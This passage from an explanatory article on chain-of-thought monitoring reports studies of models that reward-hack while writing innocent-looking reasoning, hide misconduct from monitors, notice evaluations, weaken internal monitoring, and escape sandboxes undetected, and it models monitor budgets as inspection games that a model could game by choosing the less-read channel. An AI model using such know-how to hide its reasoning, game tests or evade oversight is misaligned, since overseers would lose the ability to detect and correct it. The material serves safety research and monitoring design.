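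### How a penalty can remove the words and leave the conduct

Reasoning models learn much of what they do through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Suppose that the coding agent from the date example earns one point if the tests pass, but loses it if a monitor finds the reasoning suspicious. With invented figures, its attempts might score as follows:

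| What the agent does | What its reasoning contains | Tests pass | Monitor objects | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | A plan for the repair | 40% | Never | 0.4 |
| Adds a special case for one date | An open account of the shortcut | Always | Always | 0 |
| Adds a special case for one date | A bland remark about dates | Always | Never | 1 |

Early in training, the agent openly describes most of its shortcuts, because nothing has discouraged it from doing so. Those attempts now score zero, so training favours honest repairs and the agent actually cheats less. Then a few attempts happen to combine a shortcut with a bland remark. These score more than twice as much as honest work does on average, so training makes them more common. The agent ends up cheating again, but no longer discloses it.

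An agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because its score depends on the test results and the wording, and the wording is easier to change than its ability to repair the function. If the honest repair always passed the tests, it would score as well as the silent shortcut, and the penalty might leave the agent honest. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks where honest work often fails, which are also the tasks where agents gain most by cheating.

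McCarthy et al. (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, found that a model penalised during training for using particular strings in its reasoning changed its wording but not its method. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that open models whose reward included a monitor's verdict likewise continued to misbehave while their reasoning looked innocent. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising specific content in the reasoning pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

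### Three tasks with a flaw in the marking

Anwar and colleagues watched this happen in small models, on tasks whose marking they had deliberately left open to cheating:

- In a maths task, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The questions were ones that another model, Llama 3 8B, had solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, so a negative number usually paid better than honest work. The instructions contained hints about the flaw.
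- In a coding task, the model saw two tests, and its reward depended only on those. A hidden third test showed the researchers whether the code was a general solution or just returned the two expected answers.
- In a translation task, the model had to restate theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It earned the reward if the statement compiled, even if the statement was trivial and had nothing to do with the theorem.

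The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. The monitor, a Qwen model of the same size, read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the monitored model was cheating.

In the first version of the experiment, the reward depended only on the flawed marking, with no penalty on the reasoning. The monitor's accuracy still fell sharply on the maths and Lean tasks. The model wrote what looked like genuine working, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. This probably happened because this kind of cheating doesn't need the reasoning. A model that answers with a negative number gets the same reward however much algebra it writes first.

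The second version also rewarded the model when the monitor judged it honest. This made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to get its cheating past the monitor and went back to cheating. A developer who checked the results at step 400 would have concluded that the added reward was working. On the other two tasks, cheating still grew, but more slowly than it had without the monitor.

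### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A third version kept the monitor in the reward and added a bonus for reasoning that predicts the output. For each prompt, the model made 16 attempts, each with its own trace and its own output. The bonus compares how probable an output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all 16:

bonus = log(probability after its own trace ÷ average probability after all 16 traces)

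Suppose one of the coding agent's traces contains a plan to return the expected answer for the odd date. After that trace, the special-case line has a probability of 0.8, but after each of the other 15 it has a probability of only 0.05. The average is about 0.10, so the bonus is the natural logarithm of about 8.3, or 2.1. If all 16 traces are so bland that the line has a probability of 0.3 after any of them, the ratio is 1 and the bonus is zero. (Anwar and colleagues also divide the bonus by the length of the output and cap it.)

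The bonus can be calculated without labeling any output as cheating, and it gives the model no feedback about what a monitor looks for. It rewards an honest account of a shortcut more than a bland one, which partly offsets the monitor's penalty for the honest account.

With the bonus, the monitor stayed accurate on the coding and maths tasks. The model gradually stopped cheating on the coding task and never started on the maths task. On both tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict. On the Lean task, cheating was much less common than before but did not disappear, and the bonus protected the monitor's accuracy less well.

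Anwar and colleagues also scored the final models' traces for coverage, on Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4:

| What the reward included | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and bonus | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The bonus clearly helped, but the middle row shows that coverage can rise while the trace becomes worse evidence of what the model does. When the monitor was added to the reward, coverage on the coding and maths tasks rose by a wide margin, but the monitor judged those same models less accurately. Legibility was almost perfect in all nine cases.

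The bonus has a more basic weakness, which follows from Anwar and colleagues' theory. It rewards any information about the output, even if none of it concerns misconduct. It also relies on the model's own probabilities, so it would reward a code that only the model could read. In a separate arithmetic task, Anwar and colleagues gave a three-billion-parameter model a direct incentive to mislead its monitor. Of five runs with the bonus, one stopped misleading the monitor, three partly succeeded in misleading it, and one produced reasoning that the monitor could not decode. That last run received by far the highest bonus, although it also became bad at arithmetic.

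### Pressure that starts with the answers

A developer might respond by training only on what users see and never scoring the reasoning. This avoids penalizing the reasoning directly, but Korbak and colleagues point out that training the answers to look good may still change the reasoning, because much the same weights usually produce both.

In 2025, Drori and colleagues described two ways this spillover happens. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may generalize to writing harmless-looking reasoning. Second, the model writes its answer after its reasoning and bases the answer on it, so harmless-looking reasoning is more likely to lead to a harmless-looking answer. When that answer earns a high score, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

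Suppose users complain about special cases, so a developer penalises the coding agent whenever its final message mentions one. Attempts whose reasoning never mentions the special case are less likely to mention it in the message, so they score better. Training reinforces them, and the reasoning becomes less informative even though no grader has read it. The user also loses the sentence that disclosed the special case.

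Each cause suggests a remedy. Drori and colleagues tried having one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, so that the two don't share weights. They also tried applying the penalty for a bad answer only to the words of the answer, and not to the reasoning. These remedies reduce the pressure but complicate training, and a developer that doesn't suspect spillover has no reason to adopt them. The habit can also carry over to kinds of task that a model did not train on, as it did in some runs with two small Qwen models.

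Nobody outside the companies knows how large this effect is in leading models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to spillover, because Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer and does not seem to distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer. His guess is informed, but no published measurement supports it.

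### Reasoning graded by mistake

Developers that try to keep reasoning hidden from graders have sometimes failed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the graders were preference models, which score how good a response seems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

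Anthropic does not know whether this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. It also describes a slower route, through the transcripts of earlier models that Mythos Preview learned from early in training. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, and some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A mistake in training one model can therefore affect its successors even after the developer has fixed it.

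Redwood lists two further cases at Anthropic. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to graders, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

The large error should have been easy to find. As Redwood notes, the graders' inputs could have been checked by reading 100 random examples. If 8 percent contained reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one would have been more than 99.9 percent. The same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of catching the smaller error, which therefore needed a different test. Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

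In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system to detect graders with access to reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that it had made a similar mistake with several models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access had scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts.

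OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score.

Redwood, which saw a draft before publication, mostly agrees. It estimates that this evidence removes about 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake raised. But it describes a case the evidence can't rule out. Suppose one in a thousand of the affected traces mentions a dangerous goal, and the grader penalizes only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

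In that case, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, because the model would have to work out how to do it. The developer would, however, lose the early evidence that the model had such a goal. Monitoring a trace that no longer contains stray remarks about goals may still be enough to stop a particular harmful act, but the trace is much weaker evidence that the model has no harmful aims.

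Redwood also warns against giving these accidents too much attention, since they affected only a small share of training. Spillover from training on answers, or learning from older models' transcripts, may have changed the reasoning more. A company could therefore prevent every such accident and still end up with uninformative traces.

### Holding a monitor back, or training for readable reasoning

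The usual advice is to keep at least one channel or monitor out of training. Anthropic's main monitors never contribute to the reward. When one of them finds a problem, the company writes a simple separate test that recreates it, tries remedies on that test, and trains the model on a third set of examples. If the monitor's results then improve, the improvement is more likely to reflect a change in the model.

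Anthropic's stress test shows why the lack of feedback matters. Its training monitor reliably caught about 90 percent of a set of realistic reward hacks. Mythos Preview then tried to disguise transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught. It never got one below the threshold for a severe problem when it had only one chance, but it got about 40 percent below that threshold when it had up to ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasons. Reinforcement learning against a monitor would give a model many more than ten rounds.

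Keeping a monitor out of training is a matter of degree, though. Developers use what their monitors find, and they should, since there is little point in running them otherwise. Korbak and colleagues note that even using a reasoning monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks may create a kind of evolutionary pressure over successive training runs, because the flaws that survive are the ones that models exploited without mentioning them. They also suggest that supervising the reasoning directly might teach models to reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to check, but they don't settle whether these benefits outweigh the risks.

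The case for training has become stronger since then. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the bonus for predictive reasoning in a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no monitor. The method concentrates the bonus on the least informative traces and limits how far training can change the outputs that follow a given trace. This limit discourages the model from giving old words a new private meaning.

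One test began with a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on the coding task and hide it from a monitor. These are the results before and after the extra training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that solve the task properly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating attempts that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other attempts that the monitor flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

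In 1,000 attempts, the model would have cheated unnoticed about 850 times before the training and about 170 times after it. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less, and the rest from better detection. The researchers found that the model had moved towards plans it already knew how to turn into correct code. A model rewarded simply for length wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of its cheating, so longer traces do not explain the better detection.

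The limit on changes to the outputs also mattered. Without it, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5 percent), but it flagged 20.1 percent of the other attempts and the model solved fewer tasks. Catch rate alone is therefore not enough to judge the training.

Another test applied the extra training to a model after compression, in which a developer trains a model to reason in fewer tokens. Compression had lowered the model's combined score for coverage and legibility. On a set of hard science questions, the extra training recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the token savings. The method also helped with a model whose reasoning had not been damaged. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be unsafe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64 to 75 percent.

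These results are consistent with the advice to keep monitors out of training. The bonus doesn't include a monitor's verdict, so a developer can train for predictive reasoning and still have a monitor that the model hasn't trained against. Rewarding the monitor's accuracy directly would bring the monitor into training, and Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this gave only limited and inconsistent gains. However, a developer that uses the bonus can no longer treat the link between reasoning and output as independent evidence that the reasoning is informative, because the model has been trained on that link.

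It is less clear whether the bonus would still work if the model understood it. To test this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that its grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 percent. They judge that models rarely gamed the bonus, because a second model found explicit attempts in only about 1 percent of traces and the average bonus changed little. They may be right, but such a large change in behaviour after a hint about the grader is not very reassuring.

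The experiments also used single answers rather than long runs with hundreds of tool calls, and nobody knows whether the gains last through further training. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating on the coding task. So training for readable reasoning looks worth adding to a developer's safeguards, but it is a poor reason to start putting monitors in the reward.

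### A game with two channels

A finished model can react to a monitor even if the monitor was kept out of its training. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models came to reason more about how their tasks were graded or overseen during some stretches of training meant only to improve their abilities. In experiments, some models concealed more once they learned that a monitor reads their reasoning. A model's expectations can affect what it does even when they are wrong, as the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face incident showed.

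Game theorists study such problems as inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to check and the other party decides whether to break a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always checks, the other party complies and the checks are wasted, but if the inspector never checks, the other party breaks the rule. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

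The same reasoning applies to an operator who can afford to read only one channel of each run. Suppose that the reasoning monitor catches 90 percent of harmful runs when the evidence is in the reasoning, and the action monitor catches 60 percent when it is in the actions. A harmful model can put the evidence in either channel, and chooses the less risky one. If the operator reads the reasoning in a share *q* of runs, chosen at random, and the actions in the rest, the chance of catching the model is

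- 0.9 × *q* if the evidence is in the reasoning
- 0.6 × (1 − *q*) if the evidence is in the actions

The model will choose the smaller of 0.9*q* and 0.6(1 − *q*), so the operator should make the smaller one as large as possible. Raising *q* increases the first and reduces the second, so the best value is where they are equal, which is *q* = 0.4.

| Share of runs in which the operator reads reasoning | Caught if evidence is in reasoning | Caught if evidence is in actions | Caught if the model chooses |
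|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 54% | 24% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The operator should therefore read reasoning 40 percent of the time and actions 60 percent of the time, which catches 36 percent of harmful runs whatever the model does. The action monitor misses more of the harmful runs it reads, so it has to read more runs to make hiding harm in the actions as risky as hiding it in the reasoning.

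For any two catch rates *a* and *b*, the operator should read the first channel in *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of runs, and will catch *a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of the harmful ones. Improving the weaker monitor therefore helps more. Raising the action monitor's rate from 60 to 70 percent would increase the overall catch rate from 36 to about 39 percent, while raising the reasoning monitor's from 90 to 100 percent would increase it only to 37.5 percent.

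Reasoning usually takes more tokens to read than actions, which changes the division again. In the earlier example, a trace had 40,000 tokens, an action log had 10,000, and the budget allowed an average of 15,000 tokens per run. With the catch rates used here, the operator could read about 27 percent of the traces and 41 percent of the action logs, and would catch about 25 percent of harmful runs whether the model kept its reasoning or its actions clean. The cascade from that example, which read the reasoning of only the 12 percent of runs that its screen flagged, would catch about 11 percent of harmful runs by a model that kept its actions clean.

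### When being caught has a cost

A catch rate of 36 percent might be enough to make misconduct not worth the risk. In the version of the game in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the offender gains *g* from a violation and loses *p* if the inspector catches it. With a 36 percent chance of being caught, the offender's expected loss exceeds the gain once *p* is more than about 2.8 times *g*.

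That version also has the awkward result that each side's odds depend only on the other side's gains and losses. If the inspector loses *k* by checking and gains *r* from a successful detection, violations occur with probability *k* ÷ *r*, however severe the penalty. A heavier penalty just lets the inspector check less often. Lowering *k* does reduce violations, because checking becomes worthwhile at a lower violation rate.

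An operator can do better by committing to a reading rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses repeated inspections and finds that if the inspector can commit to its random strategy, the other party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. Committing is easier for an AI company than for a police force, since software can select runs at random and read them whether or not anything seems wrong. The operator loses this advantage if it cuts the rate to save money after a few uneventful months.

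For an AI model, however, it is unclear what *p* would be. Being caught might mean a blocked action, retraining or withdrawal from service, and nobody can be confident that any of these would affect a given model's choices the way a fine affects a person's. If the harm is irreversible and a single success would achieve the model's goal, a later penalty may not deter it at all.

### What the 40 percent depends on

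The calculation assumes that the model knows how often the operator reads each channel, but not which one the operator will read in a given run. A model might learn these rates from documentation, earlier runs or other agents. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared what they had worked out about their grader. A model that guesses the rates wrongly might hide evidence of misbehavior from a channel the operator never reads and leave it visible in one the operator does read.

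The game also assumes, more doubtfully, that the model can choose which channel the evidence appears in. The model has no such choice with a deletion, which always shows in the actions, or with sandbagging that shows only in the reasoning. The game applies only to harms between these extremes, such as a fraud that the model could either plan in its reasoning or spread over many ordinary-looking steps. Even then, the model needs enough control over its reasoning to keep the plan out of it. OpenAI has presented its models' poor control over their reasoning as a reassuring limitation, though Anthropic saw signs that this control had improved modestly in Mythos Preview.

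The guarantee also depends on the catch rates staying fixed, and training can lower them. If training pressure cut the reasoning monitor's rate from 90 to 10 percent, the guaranteed catch rate would fall from 36 to about 9 percent. Under the formula, the operator would then read the reasoning in 86 percent of runs, because that is where the model would hide. At that point, restricting what the agent can do would make more sense than reading more of a channel that reveals so little. The guarantee is always lower than the weaker monitor's catch rate, so damage to one channel also reduces the value of the other.

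Finally, the game assumes that every harmful run comes from a model that plans around its monitors. Suppose instead that only some harmful runs adapt, and the rest are careless and leave evidence in both channels. Always reading the reasoning catches 90 percent of the careless runs and none of the adapting ones. The 40 percent policy catches 72 percent of the careless runs and 36 percent of the adapting ones. The two policies catch the same number when a third of harmful runs adapt. If one in ten adapts, always reading the reasoning catches 81 percent of harmful runs, all of them careless. The 40 percent policy catches 68 percent, but these include some adapting runs.

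## Is written reasoning becoming a weaker guide?

The 40 percent policy relies on two catch rates, and both can fall even if nobody trains a model against a monitor. A more capable model may solve more of a problem before it has to write anything down, and it may have more control over what it writes. Researchers measured both changes in 2026. They also found that some of the newest models were better at getting past monitors that read only actions.

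### From almost no control to a good deal

Reasoning controllability is how far a model can shape or omit content in its reasoning trace when asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

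The 13 models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding did not cause the low scores. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten.

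OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that cannot stick to lowercase letters may also be unable to keep a plan out of its reasoning. But the researchers did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, so OpenAI began publishing new models' scores as an early warning.

The scores rose sharply within six months. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra's system card, quotes results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of them, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Comparing traces of similar length makes sense because shorter ones are easier to control. Astra tends to write less than its predecessors, so its advantage is probably larger in ordinary use.

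UK AISI tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning, a skill closer to what an overseer fears. Taylor and colleagues, who published the results in December 2026, wrote that some properties that make agents monitorable were weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting what the researchers named, but they still had difficulty keeping this up over traces of tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test does not show how often they would omit something without being told to.

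### Forty minutes of unwritten mathematics

UK AISI also measured the hardest maths problems that models could solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra reached about 40 minutes, up from about 6 for the best model UK AISI had tested before it.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* cites an estimate by Gould and colleagues that the length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning has roughly doubled each year. At that rate, going from 6 to 40 minutes would take about two years and nine months. The two measures may not be comparable, but the jump is far above the trend.

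The newer figure may be too high because Astra's training data could have included the test problems. UK AISI had earlier estimated about 30 minutes for Astra's system card, after a short period of testing. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the institute warned then that this estimate might be too high for the same reason. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

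If the figure is roughly right, the argument from necessity covers fewer tasks than it did a year ago. A model like Astra might need no written reasoning for those of METR's side tasks that would take a person only a few minutes. But a maths problem comes with everything the solver needs, while an agent that wants to sabotage a company's systems has to look around, try things and react to the results. The 40-minute figure for maths done without written reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily apply to sabotage.

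OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra could not hide reasoning that a task required, so the company concluded that evasion is probably limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a plotter can use a notebook to list train times, for example, without writing down the plot. Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment supports the objection, since the model needed its trace to reach a diagnosis but almost never gave the patient's sex as a reason. OpenAI's limit probably holds when the incriminating part of a scheme is itself hard to work out, but it is much less certain when that part is a simple decision.

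### Actions have become a weaker fallback

In another UK AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what an agent can reach and do. The monitor read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its genuine attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The rate was 32 percent for the newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

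These percentages exclude refusals, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do once it tries. But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs (45 percent of the remaining 36 percent). UK AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, which might refuse less often than the version customers use.

The rise from under 15 to 45 percent may reflect more escapes rather than a monitor that got worse at reading actions, because the figure counts attempts that both escape and avoid detection. Suppose an older model escapes in 30 percent of its attempts and a newer one in 90 percent, and the monitor catches half of each model's escapes. Undetected escapes then triple from 15 to 45 percent of attempts, although the monitor is as good as before. The operator is worse off either way, but the remedy depends on the cause.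 A better monitor catches more of the escapes that occur, while a stronger sandbox prevents some of them.

凤凰网 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the cases in which escaping the sandbox took the most complex actions. A long series of odd commands gives a monitor many chances to detect a problem, as METR found with conspicuous side tasks. Escaping a weak sandbox may take only one or two commands, and a skilled agent may get them right the first time, without the failed attempts that would have exposed a less skilled one.

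OpenAI's own tests were more encouraging. Astra's actions and outputs were more informative than its predecessor's, but this was partly because Astra hid less well in one test. Together, these results show that an operator cannot assume that actions will make up for whatever disappears from the reasoning, though they don't show that actions are becoming less informative everywhere.

### Models that notice the monitor

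Some models behave differently when they think someone is watching, which makes all these measurements harder to interpret. In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

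A catch rate from a test could therefore be wrong in either direction, because the model may suspect it is being tested. If that suspicion makes it behave better, it will misbehave more in ordinary work than it did in the test. But a model may also write less when it expects a reader, in which case its reasoning may reveal more in ordinary work, at least until it comes to expect a reader there too.

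Real incidents so far look less worrying than the tests. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but they did so openly in their reasoning, as in the Hugging Face incident. This is limited evidence about what more capable models will do.

### What makes reasoning less necessary

In a November 2026 study, OpenAI looked for causes across the whole process of building a model. The researchers examined pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text; architecture, the design of the network; reinforcement learning; and training on text written by other models. They tracked how each affects what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control its reasoning.

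Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning. The study measured pretraining by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If that probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four tokens. If it rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. A plausible reason for the link is that some tokens are hard to predict without working something out. For example, to predict the number after "the total is", a model has to do the addition inside its layers.

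draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. A correlation across models cannot separate perplexity from everything else that improves at the same time, such as size and data. But if the link is causal, it is awkward for developers, because lower perplexity is the whole purpose of pretraining. A company can stop grading reasoning traces, but it will hardly stop making its models better at predicting text.

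Reinforcement learning and model-generated data mainly affected models' control over their reasoning, which both can increase. For reinforcement learning, this seems to contradict the March finding that it made one small model much less able to control its reasoning. In the March study, control also fell when models reasoned for longer, so the effect may depend on whether training lengthens or shortens the reasoning. A model trained on model-generated data might pick up the habits of the models that wrote it. Anthropic thinks old incentives could have reached Mythos Preview this way.

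People disagree about how much of Astra's decline came from general progress. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not intend this. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, the technique behind Wang and colleagues' looped models, but OpenAI denies that this was the cause.

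*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline, but argues that the drop is too far out of line with earlier models for capability to be the only cause. It also notes that the losses were concentrated in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it. The model may have been protecting itself, but the same pattern would appear if those tasks needed less reasoning. The cause matters because a developer can reverse a mistake in its own training, whereas a side effect of better pretraining will eventually affect every developer.

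### Why the two measures are only proxies

An operator wants to know how often a monitor will catch a bad run. Measures of unwritten reasoning and controllability don't capture this directly, and OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies.

A model that can reason without writing its steps down may still tend to write them down. An operator can use evidence of this ability to identify which reasoning traces are no longer dependable, but not to predict which ones will actually leave the reasoning out.

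Controllability is also an ability, and the March test measured it mostly with instructions about style. A model might be able to write a whole trace in lowercase but unable to leave out a plan it needs to think through. A model that fails every instruction might still omit an influence, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses, without being asked to. The March researchers would rather have tested whether models that pursue bad goals of their own can keep those goals out of their reasoning, but they had no such models, so they tested obedience to harmless instructions instead.

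*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether models become harder to monitor as they gain more control over their written reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* has since provided some evidence that they do, though less so for side tasks that need written reasoning or many steps. The models in that study gained this control through training designed for the experiment, so a model that gains it as a by-product of general progress might not become as hard to monitor.

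Proxies are still useful because direct measurement requires runs in which the model misbehaves, and a well-behaved model produces few of them. A developer can also test unwritten reasoning early, before a model becomes an agent. When both proxies move in the wrong direction together, as they did for Astra, it is hard to see why monitoring the model's reasoning would get easier. OpenAI concludes from the two proxies that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve.

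### What this does to a budget

If reasoning contains less evidence than it used to, an operator should spend less on reading it and more on reading actions only if actions remain as informative as they were. When the action monitor misses more bad runs, it leaves more for the reasoning monitor to find.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an action monitor catches 60 percent of harmful runs and a reasoning monitor catches half of the rest. The reasoning monitor then adds 20 percentage points to the share caught. If the action monitor's rate falls to 40 percent, it misses 60 percent of harmful runs, and the reasoning monitor still adds 20 points even if it catches only a third of those.

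The next table uses the 40,000-token trace from the earlier budget example. In the last row, the trace is half as long because newer models may write less.

| What has changed | Caught from actions | Added by reasoning | Total caught | Points added per 10,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 20% | 80% | 5.0 |
| Reasoning monitor half as good | 60% | 10% | 70% | 2.5 |
| Action monitor catches 40% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 7.5 |
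| Both | 40% | 15% | 55% | 3.8 |
| Both, and traces half as long | 40% | 15% | 55% | 7.5 |

Reading actions first is the best use of tokens in every row, because the action log is short. The value of a token spent on reasoning can fall, hardly change or rise, depending on which monitor weakens faster and how much shorter the traces become, but the total falls in every case. When both monitors weaken, dividing the same budget better recovers little of the loss, so the operator needs a new source of evidence or a less powerful agent.

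The table assumes that the reasoning monitor does as well on runs the action monitor misses as on other runs. That may be too optimistic, because an agent skilled enough to leave a clean action log may also write down little of its reasoning, and then both monitors will miss the same runs.

Operators may gain more from changing which reasoning traces they read than from changing how many. Written reasoning is losing most of its value on short tasks, which models can increasingly do without writing out their reasoning. It is keeping more of its value on long tasks, where models have to write and struggle to control what they write. An operator could therefore focus its monitoring of reasoning on long, difficult runs. But these traces take the most resources to read, and monitors become less accurate as the amount of harmless text around the evidence grows. Methods such as extract-and-evaluate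 would be most useful here.

A simple check for a sudden drop in the amount of reasoning might also be worthwhile. If an agent usually writes 5,000 tokens before a certain kind of database change and this time writes 50, a program can flag the run by counting tokens, without interpreting the text. Nobody seems to have measured how well this would work, and it would also flag an agent that writes less because it has got better at the job.

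Customers who cannot read their agent's reasoning are not directly affected when that reasoning becomes less informative. However, they can monitor only the agent's actions and final answers, so UK AISI's sandbox result should worry them more than it worries the developer.

### Keeping reasoning readable

One response is to train for readable reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues did with a bonus for traces that predict the output. They also report that, on three benchmarks, their method improved the predictions of probes that read a model's activations. If this holds for larger models, the same training could help two kinds of monitor, which would make it easier to justify.

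An easier approach is to ask models to be open in their reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* found that prompts telling models to be open about hidden aims recovered much of the lost evidence, and sometimes more than the original model had provided. But OpenAI found that Astra could make its reasoning less revealing on request and did not seem able to make it more revealing. Asking for openness is also least likely to work on an agent that has a reason to refuse.

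According to plans quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI intends to find out why controllability rose and whether later training runs can reverse it. The company is also looking for training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to disguise it. It admits "real uncertainty" about whether any of this will work.

Competition may lead developers to abandon even a method that works. If silent reasoning is faster or cheaper, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable could fall behind one that doesn't. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against such a race. In a position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file that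 report with the EU's AI Office.

draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' unwritten abilities change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Legal scholars have joined in as well. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Publication would let outsiders notice a race early, and it costs little. It would not stop a company that had decided the performance was worth it.

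### Reading activations and limiting permissions

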